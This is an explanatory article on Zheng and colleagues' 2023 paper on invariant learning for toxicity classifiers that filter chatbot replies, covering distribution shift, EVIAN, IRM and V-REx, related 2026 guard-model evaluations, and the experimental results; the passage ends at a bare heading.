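# Controlled Text Generation as Invariant Learning (Zheng, Shi, Vafa, Feder and Blei, 2023)

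## Filtering generated text and the problem of unfamiliar prompts

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model to produce text with a chosen attribute of style, such as a formal tone, or content, such as the absence of insults. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the example of a chatbot open to a large public. People ask it for advice, look things up, or play with it to see what it can do. The chatbot's owner wants them to be free to type whatever they like, but wants none of the replies to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

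One simple answer is filtering. The owner collects texts that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic and uses them to train an attribute classifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. When a user sends a prompt, the language model writes several replies and the system keeps one that the classifier accepts. Other researchers fine-tune the language model itself, or use a classifier to shift the odds of each word as the model writes. Filtering leaves the language model unchanged, but it wastes computation because the system discards some of what it generates, and it works only as well as its classifier.

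Zheng and colleagues argue that a classifier with good test scores will probably do worse when it filters a chatbot's replies. The usual test uses text from the same source as the training data, but a chatbot's replies come from a language model, and each prompt produces a different range of them. This kind of difference between a classifier's training data and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. Zheng and colleagues propose addressing it with invariant learning, which trains the classifier to perform consistently across several groups of text.

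### Origins of the paper

All five authors, Carolina Zheng, Claudia Shi, Keyon Vafa, Amir Feder and David Blei, were at Columbia University, and Shi was also at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. In 2022 Shi, Zheng and colleagues presented a first version under the same title at a workshop on distribution shifts at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In the abstract, they wrote that their inspiration was causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causal factors behind raw data, and said that researchers had developed the methods mainly for images. Zheng and colleagues published the full paper in July 2023 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Zheng and Shi contributed equally and tossed a coin to decide the order of their names.

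The paper continued Feder's existing line of work. On a personal web page from around 2021, Feder, then a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, described the goal as bringing causality into language processing to make models more robust and easier to interpret. To estimate how much a concept in a text affects a model's predictions, Feder, Oved and colleagues had trained a second version of the model's internal representation without that concept in *CausaLM* (2020). *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), by Wald, Feder, Greenfeld and Shalit, is closer to the 2023 paper. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and Wald and colleagues proved, for linear models, that calibration on several domains at once rules out reliance on misleading correlations. They regarded the proof as motivation for their method rather than a full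 justification, since it assumes unlimited data as well as linearity.

### The target and its substitute

Let h be the prompt, which in a chatbot can stand for the whole conversation so far. Given h, the language model produces each possible text x with probability p_h(x). Each prompt therefore has its own distribution p_h, called the deployment distribution. Let y = 1 if a text is toxic and y = 0 if it is not, and let p∗(y|x) be the true probability of label y for text x. Zheng and colleagues assume that this probability exists for every text and does not depend on where the text appears, so the same sentence is as likely to be toxic on a forum as in a chatbot's reply.

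The owner wants replies from the language model's own distribution, restricted to the clean ones:

target(x) = p_h(x) p∗(y=0|x) / Z_h

The formula multiplies each text's probability by the chance that the text is clean, then divides by Z_h so that the results add up to one. Z_h is the clean share of the model's output for that prompt.

Nobody knows p∗, so the filter uses a fitted classifier p_θ instead, where θ is the classifier's trained parameters. The filtered distribution is proportional to p_h(x) p_θ(y=0|x). To sample from it, a system draws a text from the language model, accepts it with probability p_θ(y=0|x), and draws again if the text is rejected. A cruder version accepts every text below a fixed toxicity score. If p_θ equals p∗, the filtered distribution matches the target exactly. Otherwise the filter lets toxic texts through, discards clean ones, or both.

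The assumption of a single rule p∗(y|x) may not hold if x is only the response, because a bare "yes" can be harmless or vile depending on the question. Present-day guard models, the classifiers that screen what goes into and comes out of chatbots, account for this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces one, defines response screening as deciding whether a response is unsafe *given* the prompt. The 2023 setup can do the same by including the conversation in x. But then an unfamiliar prompt changes the classifier's input directly, as well as through the replies it draws out, which makes the shift larger.

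### Training risk and deployment risk

How does the owner obtain p_θ? Ordinary training takes a labelled dataset, whose texts follow some distribution p_D(x), and looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

R_D(θ) = average of −log p_θ(y|x), with x from p_D(x) and y from p∗(y|x)

The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and grows quickly as that probability falls. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. R_D is the training risk. The chatbot's users are affected by the deployment risk R_h(θ), which is the same average but with x drawn from p_h(x), the distribution of replies to prompt h. Since people will send many different prompts, the owner needs R_h to be low for many values of h, but minimizing R_D does not guarantee that for any of them.

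A classifier identical to p∗ would minimize both risks, so the distinction between them would disappear with a flexible enough model and unlimited training data covering every kind of text. But real datasets cover only a small part of possible text, and errors outside that part add little or nothing to R_D.

Zheng and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a classifier which does well on many prompts will filter better even for an owner who cares about only one. This is hard to accept as a general rule. Given plenty of labelled replies to that one prompt, the owner could minimize its R_h directly, and no classifier of the same type could do better on that prompt. The claim is more plausible when such labels are missing, as they usually are.

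### Bad grammar as a warning sign

Suppose the training data come from an internet forum where civil posts tend to be grammatical and toxic posts tend to be full of mistakes. A classifier trained on them can lower its loss by treating bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. This works on other posts from the same forum. But if the classifier is then used to filter a language model that writes only grammatical sentences, the classifier passes toxic replies because their grammar is good. The link between grammar and toxicity is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not elsewhere.

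The link can change while p∗(y|x) stays fixed because the true rule applies to whole texts, while the toxicity rate among grammatical texts is an average of that rule over all the grammatical texts in a given source. That average depends on which grammatical texts the source contains. They are mostly polite on the forum, but may not be in a language model's replies to a hostile prompt.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), describes the same failure in a medical setting. A research centre trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis from patient records collected at several hospitals, which differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write. The classifier learns to use features such as formatting, because formatting reveals the hospital and the hospital predicts the diagnosis. Its accuracy drops at a new hospital.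 According to the survey, a spurious correlation requires two conditions: an outside factor (here the hospital) carries information about both the text and the label, and the relationship between that factor and the label is not guaranteed to hold in general.

In the medical case, a diagnosis shapes the record that a doctor writes, so the same wording can be stronger evidence of a disease where that disease is more common. But in content moderation, as the survey notes, the label is an effect of the text, because somebody reads the words and judges them. Assuming a single p∗(y|x) for all sources is therefore more reasonable for toxicity than for diagnoses, provided that the people judging the text have similar standards.

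### What a missed shift costs

In an invented example, a language model writes 1,000 replies to a familiar prompt, and 100 of them are toxic. The filter accepts 95% of the clean replies, or 855, and catches 90% of the toxic ones, so 10 get through. About 1.2% of the 865 accepted replies are toxic. With a new kind of prompt, 10% of the replies are still toxic and the filter still accepts 95% of the clean ones, but it catches only 40% of the toxic ones, perhaps because they are better written than those in its training data. Of the 915 replies it accepts, 60 are toxic, or about 6.6%, so a user is between five and six times as likely to see a toxic reply as before.

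The number of rejections, meanwhile, falls from 135 to 85. The new prompt would look safer to an owner who counts rejections and has no labels for the new replies. Those labels can be hard to get. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, point out that privacy rules and contracts often forbid people to read what users send to a deployed system, so its operators can see a guard model's decisions but cannot check them.

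A catch rate of 40% is also plausible. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested three openly available guard models on 13 public datasets of harmful, manipulative and harmless inputs. Average accuracy was between 58% and 69%. Averaged over the datasets, the weakest model, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, missed 59% of the inputs it should have flagged, and the other two missed 46% and 49%. Not all of these misses are due to distribution shift in the 2023 paper's sense, since a guard model may never have been meant to detect some of the attack types in the collection, but an operator who uses it against those attacks still has the same problem.

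### Classifiers from 2026

Two further results from 2026 directly compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. The larger drop comes from a shared task, a competition in which several teams build systems for the same data. In PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* (2026), teams had to decide, among other things, whether the reasoning that an AI model writes out before its answer is safe. Systems were scored by macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the safe and unsafe classes. F1 combines the share of the cases a classifier flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that a classifier built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the hidden test. Given the mix of labels in the test, tossing a coin would have scored about 0.50.

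The test data differed greatly from the training data. Training examples had 40 or more steps and were in a single language, while test examples averaged five steps and came in more than 15 languages. By PAN's counts, about 15% of the training examples were unsafe or potentially unsafe, against 55% of the test examples. Most chatbots would not face so large a change overnight, and even here not every system failed. Condrey also tried a simple word-frequency model, which scored lower than XLM-RoBERTa on validation (0.793) but higher on the test (0.500). Condrey's final entry dropped the trained classifier and asked separately whether the user's request was harmful and whether the model had refused it, along with other signals. It scored 0.66, and the winning team scored 0.75. Still, the organisers found that strong validation scores often dropped on the hidden tests, so choosing a filter by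 its validation score is risky.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) made the more controlled comparison in February. Its classifiers try to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, and the data are about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin reports AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so chance is 0.5. The AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from datasets that also supplied training data. When Fomin left one entire dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the pooled AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier therefore misranked about 88 pairs in 1,000 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with about 3 on familiar ones. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

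Part of the explanation is that the classifier can use shortcuts like the forum's grammar. Several of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and several only harmless ones, so a classifier can score well by recognising the source, for instance by treating anything formatted like an office email as harmless. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. That is suggestive, but Fomin doesn't attribute the whole gap to these shortcuts, because removing the 14 that the analysis had identified changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Unlike the chatbot case, the study classifies what users send rather than what the model writes. It also measures a fixed change of source, so it provides little evidence about attackers who adapt to the filter.

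Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples and removing the directions in the activations that reveal which dataset an example came from. The best improved the result on unseen datasets by 0.7 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 1.75. The seven did not include the penalty on uneven performance that Zheng and colleagues use.

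## Building environments and training an invariant classifier

A penalty on uneven performance compares groups of text, which Zheng and colleagues call environments. Each environment e has its own distribution of texts p_e(x), but the labels in every environment follow the same rule p∗(y|x). Each prompt to the chatbot also defines an environment. The owner has labelled replies for few prompts, if any, so groups of training texts have to serve as the environments instead. A classifier that does about equally well in every group is less likely to depend on a correlation that holds in only some of them.

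### Splitting by existing labels

Sometimes a dataset already records where its texts came from. If bad grammar goes with toxicity on Reddit but not in the comments section of the *New York Times*, keeping the two sources apart exposes the difference, while pooling them would only make the correlation look weaker. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, complain that common practice throws this information away. For example, the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled the images so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, which discarded any record of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

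Zheng and colleagues trained on CivilComments, which contains comments from a single online news platform, so they could not split the data into environments by source. They tried splitting at the median date and at the median number of identity mentions, such as references to a religion or a race.

Not every split is useful. Two random halves follow the same distribution, so correlations differ between them only by chance. One text per environment is too few to show which correlations hold there. A badly chosen variable can also break the rule that is supposed to stay fixed across environments, p∗(y|x). If the owner puts every toxic comment in one environment and every clean one in the other, a borderline comment is certain to be toxic in the first and clean in the second, so there is no stable rule to learn. Splitting by what the text says avoids this problem, because p∗(y|x) already takes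 the whole text into account.

### EVIAN

Often the owner doesn't know which correlations are misleading and has no obvious label to split by. For this case Zheng and colleagues propose EVIAN, short for "Environments via Negativa". It requires a way of corrupting text that destroys the genuine connection with toxicity and leaves a misleading one in place. The procedure has three steps:

1. Corrupt every training text x_i to get x̃_i, and keep its label y_i.
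2. Train a classifier g to predict y_i from x̃_i. If the corruption worked, g can only be using misleading correlations.
3. Rank the texts by g's predictions and cut the ranking into K groups of equal size. Each group is an environment, and it contains the original texts, not the corrupted ones.

The experiments used logistic regression for g and mostly K = 2. If g gives one comment a toxicity of 0.8 and another 0.1, the two go into different halves. The texts within a half should contain roughly similar amounts of misleading evidence, which makes that evidence less useful for telling toxic texts from clean ones in that half.

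The method depends on the choice of corruption, and Zheng and colleagues tried two. One scrambles the order of the words. In their example, swapping the first two words of "We shouldn't respect people from minority backgrounds" turns it into a question that implies the opposite. The two sentences contain the same words, but annotators are more likely to call the first toxic. In the experiments, they reduced words to their dictionary forms, removed punctuation and kept the top 1,000 words as features, so g could use the words in a comment but not their order.

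The assumption holds for that pair of sentences but fails for ordinary abuse. The word "idiot" remains after scrambling and is usually good evidence of toxicity. The classifier g will therefore learn partly from genuine signs of toxicity, and the high-scoring half will fill up with openly abusive comments. Training for consistency across the two halves could then make the invariant classifier rely less on words that do indicate toxicity.

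The other corruption discards the text and keeps only its metadata. Zheng and colleagues give the commenter's ID as an example, and argue that any link between an ID and toxicity must be spurious because the ID isn't part of the text. The experiments instead used the dataset's identity attributes, which mark mentions of groups such as Muslims, women or disabled people, together with a score for sexually explicit content. These annotations describe what the comment says, so the "metadata" is a summary of the text.

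The choice is still reasonable for identity mentions. If hostile comments often mention a particular group, a classifier can learn to treat any mention of that group as a sign of hostility, and would then unfairly flag civil comments about it. The choice is harder to justify for sexual explicitness, which can be what makes a comment rude.

### The training objective

Once each text has an environment, training can begin. Zheng and colleagues start from invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced. Let R_e(θ) be the classifier's average loss in environment e. With m environments, the objective is:

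minimize R_1(θ) + … + R_m(θ), subject to θ minimizing R_e(θ) in every environment e

Taken literally, with θ standing for the whole classifier, the constraint doesn't help. If some θ is the best possible in every environment, it also has the lowest possible total loss, and any other θ with that total must be the best in every environment too, so ordinary training on the pooled data would find the same classifiers. If no such θ exists, the problem has no solution.

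The original version by Arjovsky and colleagues avoids this by splitting the classifier into Φ, which turns the input into features, and w, which turns the features into a prediction. Only w has to be the best possible in each environment, given the features it receives, so training can satisfy the constraint by leaving a feature out. If Φ includes grammar, the best w for Reddit gives it weight, while the best w for the newspaper gives it none. If Φ leaves grammar out, the same w may be best for both.

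Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea by training classifiers to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then made the colour agree with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, because the classifier relied mainly on colour. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would have scored 75% in both.

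Solving the IRM problem exactly is hard because each constraint contains its own training problem. Each time Φ changes, a program has to find the best w again in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used a substitute, IRMv1, which multiplies the classifier's scores by a dummy number fixed at 1 and adds a penalty if changing that number slightly would lower the loss in any environment.

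### V-REx with two environments

Zheng and colleagues mainly use a simpler substitute called V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss:

R_V-REx(θ) = R_1(θ) + … + R_m(θ) + β · Var(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ))

The penalty weight β sets how much consistency matters. When β = 0 and the environments are of equal size, V-REx is the same as ERM.

Suppose an uneven classifier has losses of 0.3 and 0.7 in two environments. Their mean is 0.5 and each is 0.2 away from it, so the population variance is 0.04 and the total is 1.0 + 0.04β. An even classifier with a loss of 0.55 in both environments has a total of 1.10 whatever β is, which is the lower total once β exceeds 2.5. A third classifier ignores the text and always predicts a 50% chance of toxicity, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, in both environments.

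| Classifier | Losses | Total at β = 0 | Total at β = 5 | Total at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.30, 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Even | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always 50% | 0.693, 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

At β = 10, the classifier that ignores the text has a lower total than the uneven one. If training never finds a classifier like the even one, a strong penalty can favour uniformly poor performance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) proves that, in general, the total grows without limit as β does, unless the losses are exactly equal.

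Training can equalize the losses by making the better one worse. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) derives how much each environment contributes to a training step. In the two-environment formula above, V-REx multiplies an environment's usual contribution by 1 + β(R_e − R̄), where R̄ is the average loss. For the uneven classifier at β = 10, the multiplier is 3 in the worse environment and −1 in the better one, so the better environment's examples now act to raise its loss. The paper suggests that this can be useful because when a model memorizes examples from one environment, only that environment's loss falls, and raising it may undo the memorization.

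Even a perfect classifier can incur the penalty. For example, one environment might contain clear-cut comments, each with a 5% or 95% chance of being toxic, and another might contain borderline comments, each with a 30% or 70% chance. The true rule p∗ has a loss of about 0.20 in the first and 0.61 in the second, because nobody can predict borderline labels reliably. Once β is above about 14, a classifier that always predicts 50% has a lower V-REx objective than p∗. IRM's condition would still hold for p∗, since it is the best possible classifier in both environments, and Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow label noise to vary between environments. An EVIAN split might well produce this kind of imbalance, with easy, clean comments in the low-scoring half and harder ones in the other.

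V-REx can also miss a shortcut completely. Suppose EVIAN puts every badly written comment in one environment, where 70% are toxic, and every well-written one in the other, where 30% are. A classifier that looks only at grammar and predicts a 70% or 30% chance of toxicity has a loss of 0.61 in both environments. The variance of the losses is zero, so V-REx doesn't penalize the shortcut. Real splits are messier, so the losses may differ enough for the penalty to have some effect, but separating texts by a shortcut doesn't guarantee that using it will lead to unequal losses.

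Zheng and colleagues also tried two methods that compare the classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes from a text before making a prediction. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) transforms the features so that their averages reflect more of each distribution's shape, then penalizes the distance between those averages in different environments. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between environments in how the features vary together. Both can fail when the true causes of the label are more common in one environment than in another, a weakness that Arjovsky and colleagues describe for feature matching in general. If one platform really is more toxic, features that detect toxicity should have different averages there.

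### When ordinary training is enough

The assumption that p∗(y|x) is fixed raises a more basic doubt about the whole approach. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ERM would already learn p∗(y|x) for any text the training distribution covers, and a misleading correlation would then add no information about the label.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, proved a version of this for cases where the inputs change but the labelling rule does not. When every environment covers the full range of inputs and the model can represent the true rule, ERM and IRM reach the same answer and need similar amounts of data. In a version of the coloured digits with a fixed labelling rule, the two methods performed about equally well. IRM did better in three other versions, where the probability of a label given the image differed between environments.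 In one of these, IRM's error was still 0.45, barely better than guessing, while ERM's was 0.7.

For toxicity, then, any gain must arise because there is too little data, the model is too limited, or the text falls outside the training range. Arjovsky and colleagues give much the same list in an imagined conversation between two students at the end of their paper. They expect ERM to predict human annotations well, and toxicity labels are human annotations.

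Too little data seems the most promising of these explanations. For their tests on generated text, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on about 22,000 comments. With so few examples, many classifiers can fit the training data. Training tends to settle on simple ones, and shortcuts are often simpler than the real rule.

The case for invariance is weaker when the model is limited. If the true rule is y = x² and the model can only fit straight lines through the origin, the only line that is best in every environment may be the flat one, which ignores x. One of the students in the dialogue would lower the penalty in such cases and go back to ERM. The data also can't establish that a classifier will work on text outside the training range. Its owner has to assume that the rule is simple enough to carry over, which is a strong assumption for a classifier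 that learned from news comments and has to judge a chatbot's replies.

### A 2026 test on text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found large gains for IRM on text when the environments clearly exposed the shortcut. They used three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. They created a shortcut in three ways for each task, giving nine settings. In one, they inserted a neutral word such as "pine" or "ash" throughout the plot descriptions. The word matched the genre label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and always pointed to the wrong genre in the test.

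IRM was more accurate than ERM on the reversed test in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in the "pine" and "ash" setting, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On familiar data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM because the shortcuts were still useful there.

These results are weaker evidence about toxicity than their size suggests. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a label given the full text stays fixed across environments, but the inserted words changed it. ERM can fail under such changes even with unlimited data. The 2026 study also used IRMv1 instead of V-REx, and trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It chose its standard penalty weight by comparing accuracy on reversed shortcuts, which an owner facing an unknown shift could not do.

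Grunenwald and colleagues also tried shortcuts that carried meaning. They added actors' names to 5% of the film reviews, putting Morgan Freeman's mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. In the test, adding the misleading name cut the ERM classifier's accuracy by 18.6 points on average. A strong IRM penalty reduced that drop to 4.9 points but lowered overall test accuracy from 0.739 to 0.704. A penalty a tenth as strong raised overall accuracy slightly, to 0.745, but the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.

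The average drop of 4.9 points understates the effect of the names, because it combines a fall and a rise that partly cancel. Under the strong penalty, accuracy on negative reviews fell by 14.8 points when Freeman's name appeared, while accuracy on positive reviews rose by 5.1 points when Sandler's did. The classifier was still reacting to the names, and for positive reviews it had begun to react in the wrong direction.

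### Changing the data instead

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) changes the training data instead of adding a penalty. Its main example is a variant of the hospital shortcut, in which a caregiver's writing style predicts the diagnosis because certain caregivers tend to see patients with certain conditions. Feder and colleagues estimate what each note would have looked like if a different caregiver had written it, by matching patients with similar medications and lab results and using a language model to represent or rewrite the text. They then train the classifier on both the real and the estimated notes, in which style predicts the diagnosis less well.

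When the task was to identify clinical conditions in notes from other hospitals, this raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 over ordinary training. IRM and MMD also helped, but substantially less. Asking a language model for more examples without the matching did worse than either. In a smaller test on restaurant reviews with an artificial shortcut, careful rewriting raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75, while the unguided examples lowered it to 0.62.

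For a toxicity filter, the same approach might mean rewriting abusive comments in good grammar and civil ones in bad grammar, with their labels unchanged. But the filter's owner would first have to know that grammar was the problem, and EVIAN is meant to work without that knowledge. Feder and colleagues also assume that the matched records capture everything that affects both who writes a note and what it says.

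## Judging the classifier on synthetic text and on GPT-3 output

Zheng and colleagues tested BERT classifiers that they had fine-tuned on CivilComments. In two synthetic tests, they planted a shortcut in the training comments and reversed it in the test comments, so they knew exactly what had changed. For the other two tests, they paid people to label text from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and didn't know in advance which shortcuts would fail.

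### Loss, F1 and calibration error

Log loss, the quantity that training minimizes, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. F1 depends only on which texts the classifier flags, however sure or unsure it is. If P is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and R is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, then:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The result lies between P and R, nearer to the lower one.

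Expected calibration error compares how sure a classifier is with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the label that the classifier favours, and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of texts in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

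If a classifier assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on 100 texts and gets 70 of them right, the gap for that bin is 0.20. Zheng and colleagues reported this measure because Feder's earlier work had linked calibration across several domains to better performance on new ones. But a low calibration error doesn't show that a classifier can detect toxicity. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* points out that a classifier that always predicts the average toxicity rate is perfectly calibrated.

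### Two planted shortcuts

In the first synthetic test, Zheng and colleagues put a marker with two possible values at the front of each of about 50,000 comments. They made the marker agree with the toxicity label with probability π, which was 0.9 in one training environment and 0.99 in the other. They also balanced the classes and flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that reads only the comment can match the flipped labels about 75% of the time at best, while the marker matches them about 95% of the time. The design closely follows the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues.

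They then varied π in the test data, from markers that always agreed with the label to markers that always disagreed. Every classifier did worse as the markers disagreed with the label more often, but V-REx did better than ERM, and a larger penalty weight β helped more. The choice of β mattered less when the test data resembled the training data.

The second experiment used about 12,000 comments, with grammar as the feature that changed between training and test. GPT-3 rewrote the toxic training comments to add grammatical mistakes, so they averaged 6.1 errors, compared with 1.8 for the clean ones. In the test set it rewrote the clean comments instead, so toxic comments averaged 1.6 errors and clean ones 6.4. Zheng and colleagues formed two environments by splitting the training comments at the median number of errors.

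| Training | β | Accuracy | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| V-REx, random split | 100 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| V-REx, grammar split | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| V-REx, grammar split | 20 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| V-REx, grammar split | 50 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| V-REx, grammar split | 100 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The best classifier raised accuracy from 0.06 to 0.16, but random guessing would have scored 0.50. It was wrong far more often than chance would explain, so it was still relying heavily on grammar.

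The split may be part of the problem, because it put most of the toxic comments in one environment and most of the clean ones in the other. V-REx can miss a shortcut that separates the environments in this way. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) shows that V-REx can also do the opposite and penalize a classifier that ignores the shortcut.

Another possible reason comes from *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026), a theoretical analysis of how different penalties weaken a feature. In its simplest model, a penalty of V-REx's general type leaves the feature with a weight proportional to 1/(m + λγ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, γ measures how much the feature's usefulness varies between environments, and m is a constant set by the data. The weight shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. The formula would predict a slow improvement that stops far short of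 removing the shortcut, but the paper's experiments used small artificial datasets and altered images of digits, so they don't establish what happened inside BERT.

Calibration error fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is more than accuracy rose. When a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence fell from about 74% to about 67%, so both lower confidence and higher accuracy reduced the calibration error.

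Neither test matches the formal setup, in which p∗(y|x) stays the same across environments. In the synthetic test, the marker is part of the text x, and its relation to the label changes between environments. If a comment's other words make it equally likely to be toxic or clean, adding the marker for "toxic" gives it a 90% chance of being toxic in one training environment and 99% in the other, but only 10% in a test where π = 0.1. The grammar test has the same problem because GPT-3 added mistakes according to the label, so a borderline comment full of errors is probably toxic in training but not in the test.

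Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, make the same observation about the coloured-digit dataset, the only one of their seven image datasets in which changing the environment also changed the true link between image and label. The synthetic tests therefore show that V-REx can weaken a planted shortcut, but they provide little evidence about a chatbot whose prompts change only the kind of text it writes.

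### Labelled text from GPT-3

The GPT-3 tests come closer to that case. One test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from web pages linked on Reddit. Zheng and colleagues chose 200 openings marked as challenging, spread evenly over four levels of toxicity, and had GPT-3 continue each five times.

They called the other set "personification". Its prompts described a heated conversation about relationships, politics, sports or religion, and asked GPT-3 for a remark by someone in a named profession. Each prompt described the remark either as controversial or as hateful, offensive and aggressive. With 25 professions, this also made 200 prompts, and GPT-3 answered each five times. In one output, which the annotators judged harmless, a plumber says that mending a relationship can take more than a wrench. In another, which they judged toxic, a librarian tells believers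 that their beliefs are misguided and harm society.

The two sets also came from different versions of GPT-3, because the newer version, used for personification, wrote few toxic continuations of the RealToxicityPrompts openings. Zheng and colleagues say each labelled set has 1,000 texts. They also say they could afford to label only half of the texts they generated, which by their own counts would leave 500.

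Three crowdworkers rated each text, and the majority decided the label. Zheng and colleagues compared these labels with those of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.36 on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.15 on personification. They suggest that text based on Reddit links is closer to the online forum text for which Perspective was designed.

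Unreliable human labels could also produce a low kappa, but they probably don't explain the one for personification. The crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well on that set, where Perspective agreed with them least. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters on a scale similar to kappa's, was 0.72. On RealToxicityPrompts it was 0.36, and that level of disagreement limits how well any classifier could have scored.

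### Choosing β with and without the answers

Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers with V-REx, MMD and CORAL on five splits of the comments: random halves, date, number of identity mentions, and the two versions of EVIAN. Each combination of method and split needed a penalty weight. For V-REx they tried 1, 5 and 10, far below the 100 that worked best in the grammar test.

Their first way of choosing β used only the training data. They cut the comments into thirds, trained on the outer two and kept the β with the lowest loss on the middle one. They then trained the final classifier on the usual two environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that holding out an environment like this assumes that the training and test environments come from a common population. Comments on a news platform and remarks by a fictional plumber don't obviously meet that assumption. The middle third is also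 an easy test, since it comes from the same platform and lies between the two thirds used for training. Fomin's 2026 study of malicious prompts used a stricter test, holding out whole datasets.

With β chosen this way, Zheng and colleagues found no significant improvement over ERM on either set. The largest drop in loss, from 0.99 to 0.89, was on personification, for MMD with the metadata version of EVIAN. That is more than the usual variation between runs, but it was the best of 15 combinations, and F1 rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. The lack of significant improvement agrees with the main finding of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who trained 45,900 networks and found that carefully implemented ERM reached state-of-the-art results on all seven of their image datasets.

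The second way was oracle validation. Zheng and colleagues split the labelled GPT-3 texts at random into two halves, chose the β with the best F1 on one half and reported results on the other. An owner could do this only after collecting labels for the chatbot's own replies. On RealToxicityPrompts there was still no statistically significant gain. On personification the results for V-REx were as follows, averaged over five runs with standard deviations in brackets:

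| Training | Loss, β from held-out environment | Loss, oracle β | F1, oracle β | Calibration error, oracle β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (no β) | 0.99 (.06) | 1.02 (.06) | 0.14 (.03) | 0.32 (.01) |
| Random split | 0.99 (.04) | 1.04 (.05) | 0.15 (.02) | 0.32 (.00) |
| Date | 1.02 (.03) | 1.07 (.04) | 0.15 (.03) | 0.33 (.01) |
| Identity mentions | 0.99 (.05) | 0.88 (.07) | 0.22 (.04) | 0.29 (.01) |
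| EVIAN-Scramble | 1.08 (.05) | 1.11 (.05) | 0.17 (.02) | 0.32 (.01) |
| EVIAN-Metadata | 1.01 (.05) | 0.69 (.04) | 0.18 (.11) | 0.21 (.02) |

Zheng and colleagues single out EVIAN-Metadata as a significant improvement. Its loss was about a third lower than ERM's, and its calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The result depended on the choice of β. Selection on the held-out environment gave 1, the weakest penalty available, while oracle selection gave 10, the strongest. Scrambling the words gave a higher loss than ERM under both selection methods.

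### A loss of 0.69

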